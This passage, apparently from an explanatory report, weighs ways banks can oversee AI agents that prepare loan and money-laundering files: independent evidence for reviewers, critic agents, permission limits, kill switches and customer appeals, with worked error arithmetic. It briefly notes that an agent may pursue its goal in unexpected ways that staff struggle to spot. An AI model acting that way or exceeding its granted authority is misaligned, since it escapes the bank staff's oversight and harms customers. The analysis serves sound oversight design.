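A bank could instead make sure the reviewer sees something the agent did not supply, such as the original bank statements, a separate credit score or notes from a call with the applicant. This directly addresses the reviewer's dependence on the memo and has more experimental support than the other designs. Microloan evaluators with rich information made better use of an algorithm's explanation than those with little information. But the AI in those experiments gave recommendations and did not write the file.

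Reviewing takes time and tests customers' patience. The banker who worried about faked documents added that treating all good applicants with suspicion would create an unfriendly environment. Some delay may still be worthwhile. *CommBank research warns against blind trust in AI* (Martin, 2026) reports that research by MIT and Commonwealth Bank of Australia concluded that "beneficial friction" in AI workflows helps staff avoid relying too much on AI.

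A second agent could do the checking more cheaply. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* describes "critic" agents that review other agents' work. A critic is less useful if it reads only the documents that misled the first agent. Suppose an agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 files, and a critic catches three-quarters of the errors it can detect. If it can detect all 20, five will remain. If ten come from forged documents that both agents accept, the critic will catch only seven or eight of the other ten, leaving 12 or 13. A telephone call to the employer might expose a forged payslip that the critic could not detect by rereading it.

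### Limiting what the agent may do

TD's agent writes a memo but cannot approve a mortgage. An agent without permission to release a payment likewise cannot release it, even when the reviewer is bored. *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* (Cao, 2026) advises banks to settle the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. Limits matter more as agents take more steps on their own. *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* (Galletti, 2026) warns that an agent may pursue its assigned goal in an unexpected way, that staff may find this hard to spot in real time, and that the problems can grow as the agent continues.

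An agent with limited authority can still make the decision in practice if adjudicators nearly always follow its memo, as with the Schufa score. In the SAS and Microsoft survey, 42% of banks had no defined way to switch off a model that crossed preset boundaries. A bank that can switch off an agent also needs staff who can still do the work by hand while it is off.

Mills (2026) reports in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* that banks already use such limits, and that the chief executive of Taktile, which sells decision software, also favours combining rules, testing and human review. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of results under tighter and looser limits.

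### Letting the agent decide and the customer appeal

A bank could also let the agent decide alone and have a person review the decision only if the customer objects. The best evidence for this approach comes from the car lender that tested full automation, where the algorithm outperformed the underwriters. Appeals would also direct staff to customers who have new information.

But appeals correct only wrong refusals. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 40 of 1,000 applicants and wrongly approves 20. If a quarter of those wrongly refused appeal and staff correct eight of the ten decisions, 32 wrong refusals remain. All 20 wrong approvals also remain, because applicants don't appeal approvals. The car-lending experiment tested automation without appeals, and its algorithm was a regression equation, not an agent reading documents that an applicant might have forged.

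The design suits small loans better than large ones, where a single wrong approval costs more. It hardly works for money laundering cases, because launderers will not complain and honest customers may not know they are under suspicion. In those cases, the bank has to look for the agent's mistakes itself.
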